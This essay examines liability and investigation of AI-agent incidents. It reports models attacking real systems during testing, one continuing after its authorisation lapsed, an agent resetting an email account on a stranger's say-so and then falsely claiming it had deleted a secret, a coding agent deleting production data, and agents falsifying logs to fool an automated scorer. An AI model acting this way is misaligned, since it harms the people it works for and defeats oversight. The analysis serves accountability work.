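Anthropic was both operator and developer, so it is the obvious defendant, though the victims could also claim against Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was still doing its own investigation. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that policy is for preventing a repeat and does not settle how a court would divide the fault.

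Intent raises a different problem here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's staff wanted the models to break into a computer, but they thought the computer was part of an exercise. They were like someone who shoots at a target on a firing range without knowing a person is standing behind it. The shooter may well be careless, but this kind of mistake usually means they did not intend to hit anyone.

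Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real, which supports this finding. Opus 4.7's behaviour is less reassuring. The model may have been pursuing the goal Anthropic gave it, but it continued after the reason for allowing the attack no longer applied. Anthropic also has an interest in calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models. It has been discussing an independent review with METR.

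### When strangers can instruct the agent

In all three incidents, it was clear whose job the agent was doing. That was often unclear in *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. They gave agents email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, who was its operator, but other people could talk to it too.

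In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner, Chris, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed resetting its whole email account, asked Natalie to confirm, and went ahead. Chris had to set up the email again, and the secret was still in the online mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of the software that connected Ash to its tools, or the company that supplied the model. They conclude that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

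The reset served Natalie's goal, and she had approved it. Chris had not approved it, but he had given Ash wide powers in an experiment meant to show what could go wrong. If the reset had harmed one of Ash's correspondents, there would be a good case under the tests for holding Chris responsible to that person and letting him recover part of the cost from Natalie.

Such a result would be harder to enforce outside a laboratory. The researchers knew one another, but a stranger can use a false name, and the agents could not reliably check who was giving them instructions. In another case, an agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails. The study deliberately looked for failures and did not estimate how common they are, so its conclusion describes a weakness in these designs, not how agents behave in general.

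### The records an operator needs

An operator can apply the tests after an incident only if it kept the right records at the time. The incidents show what is missing when an operator did not keep those records.

| Record | What to keep | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt and standing rule, with the identity of whoever gave it | Ash followed instructions from someone who was not its owner |
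| Permissions | What each credential could do on the day, whatever its intended use | PocketOS did not know that its token could delete data |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they could see | Ash asked Natalie to confirm, and not Chris |
| Actions | Each tool call, its time, and the reasoning that came before it | OpenAI's logs gave METR no times for individual actions |
| Model version | The exact model and settings, in a form that investigators can run | METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack |
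| Test results and warnings | Each result or alert, who read it, and what they did about it | OpenAI's staff and leaders had different pictures of the risk |

OpenAI had good reason to lock away the research model after the attack, but this meant nobody outside the company could repeat the events with one fact changed, which is the most practical test of an agent's goal. A restricted copy that approved investigators can run would allow this test while keeping the model secure. An operator that rents its model usually can't keep a copy, so its contract should require the provider or developer to keep one for a fixed period.

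The records also have to be stored where the agent cannot change them. Shapira and colleagues' agents could rewrite the files containing their own operating instructions, so an investigator who read those files after an incident might not see the owner's original version. Records should also be kept for months. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in July only because it still had the logs.

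### How an investigation can go wrong

OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Because hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, an investigator should list what each person had seen by a given date and ask how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is hard to judge this way, because OpenAI has not said how often such alerts occurred. The restart on 7 July is easier to criticise, since staff had found a serious break-in two days earlier.

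It is fairer to criticise Anthropic for not checking whether the machines were online than for not noticing its incidents sooner by reading more logs. That check would not have depended on luck. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one.

Logs can be incomplete or false. METR estimates that it had logs of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 of the logs, about 7%, agents had falsified entries to show one command while they ran another. The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests to prepare for fooling an automatic scorer, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The target's own records are a useful check. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events before it knew whose model had attacked it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says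 Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

An agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence still. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret when it had not. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. Like any explanation written afterwards, this list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, even though it sounds like an admission of guilt. It also doesn't show that the rules were in the agent's instructions at the time. The original prompt would show whether they were.

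Summaries can add further errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The press report in the AI Incident Database instead describes an agent that understood its task, met an obstacle and chose a drastic way round it. Misinterpreting the task would be a mistake, whereas choosing that way round the obstacle would be using an unauthorised method. An insurer whose policy treats the two differently could reach the wrong decision by relying on the summary.

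Large investigations also depend on AI to read the logs. Many of the logs in the Hugging Face case were millions of words or word fragments long, and METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse them in six days with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked an agent for a second review, which suggested that the first review had overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

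Finally, the company under investigation may decide what the investigators can examine. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. The independent evidence is therefore strongest on what the agents did and why, while the evidence on what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen comes almost entirely from OpenAI. If Hugging Face sued, it could ask a court to order OpenAI to release the internal alerts and messages it still had from May to July.
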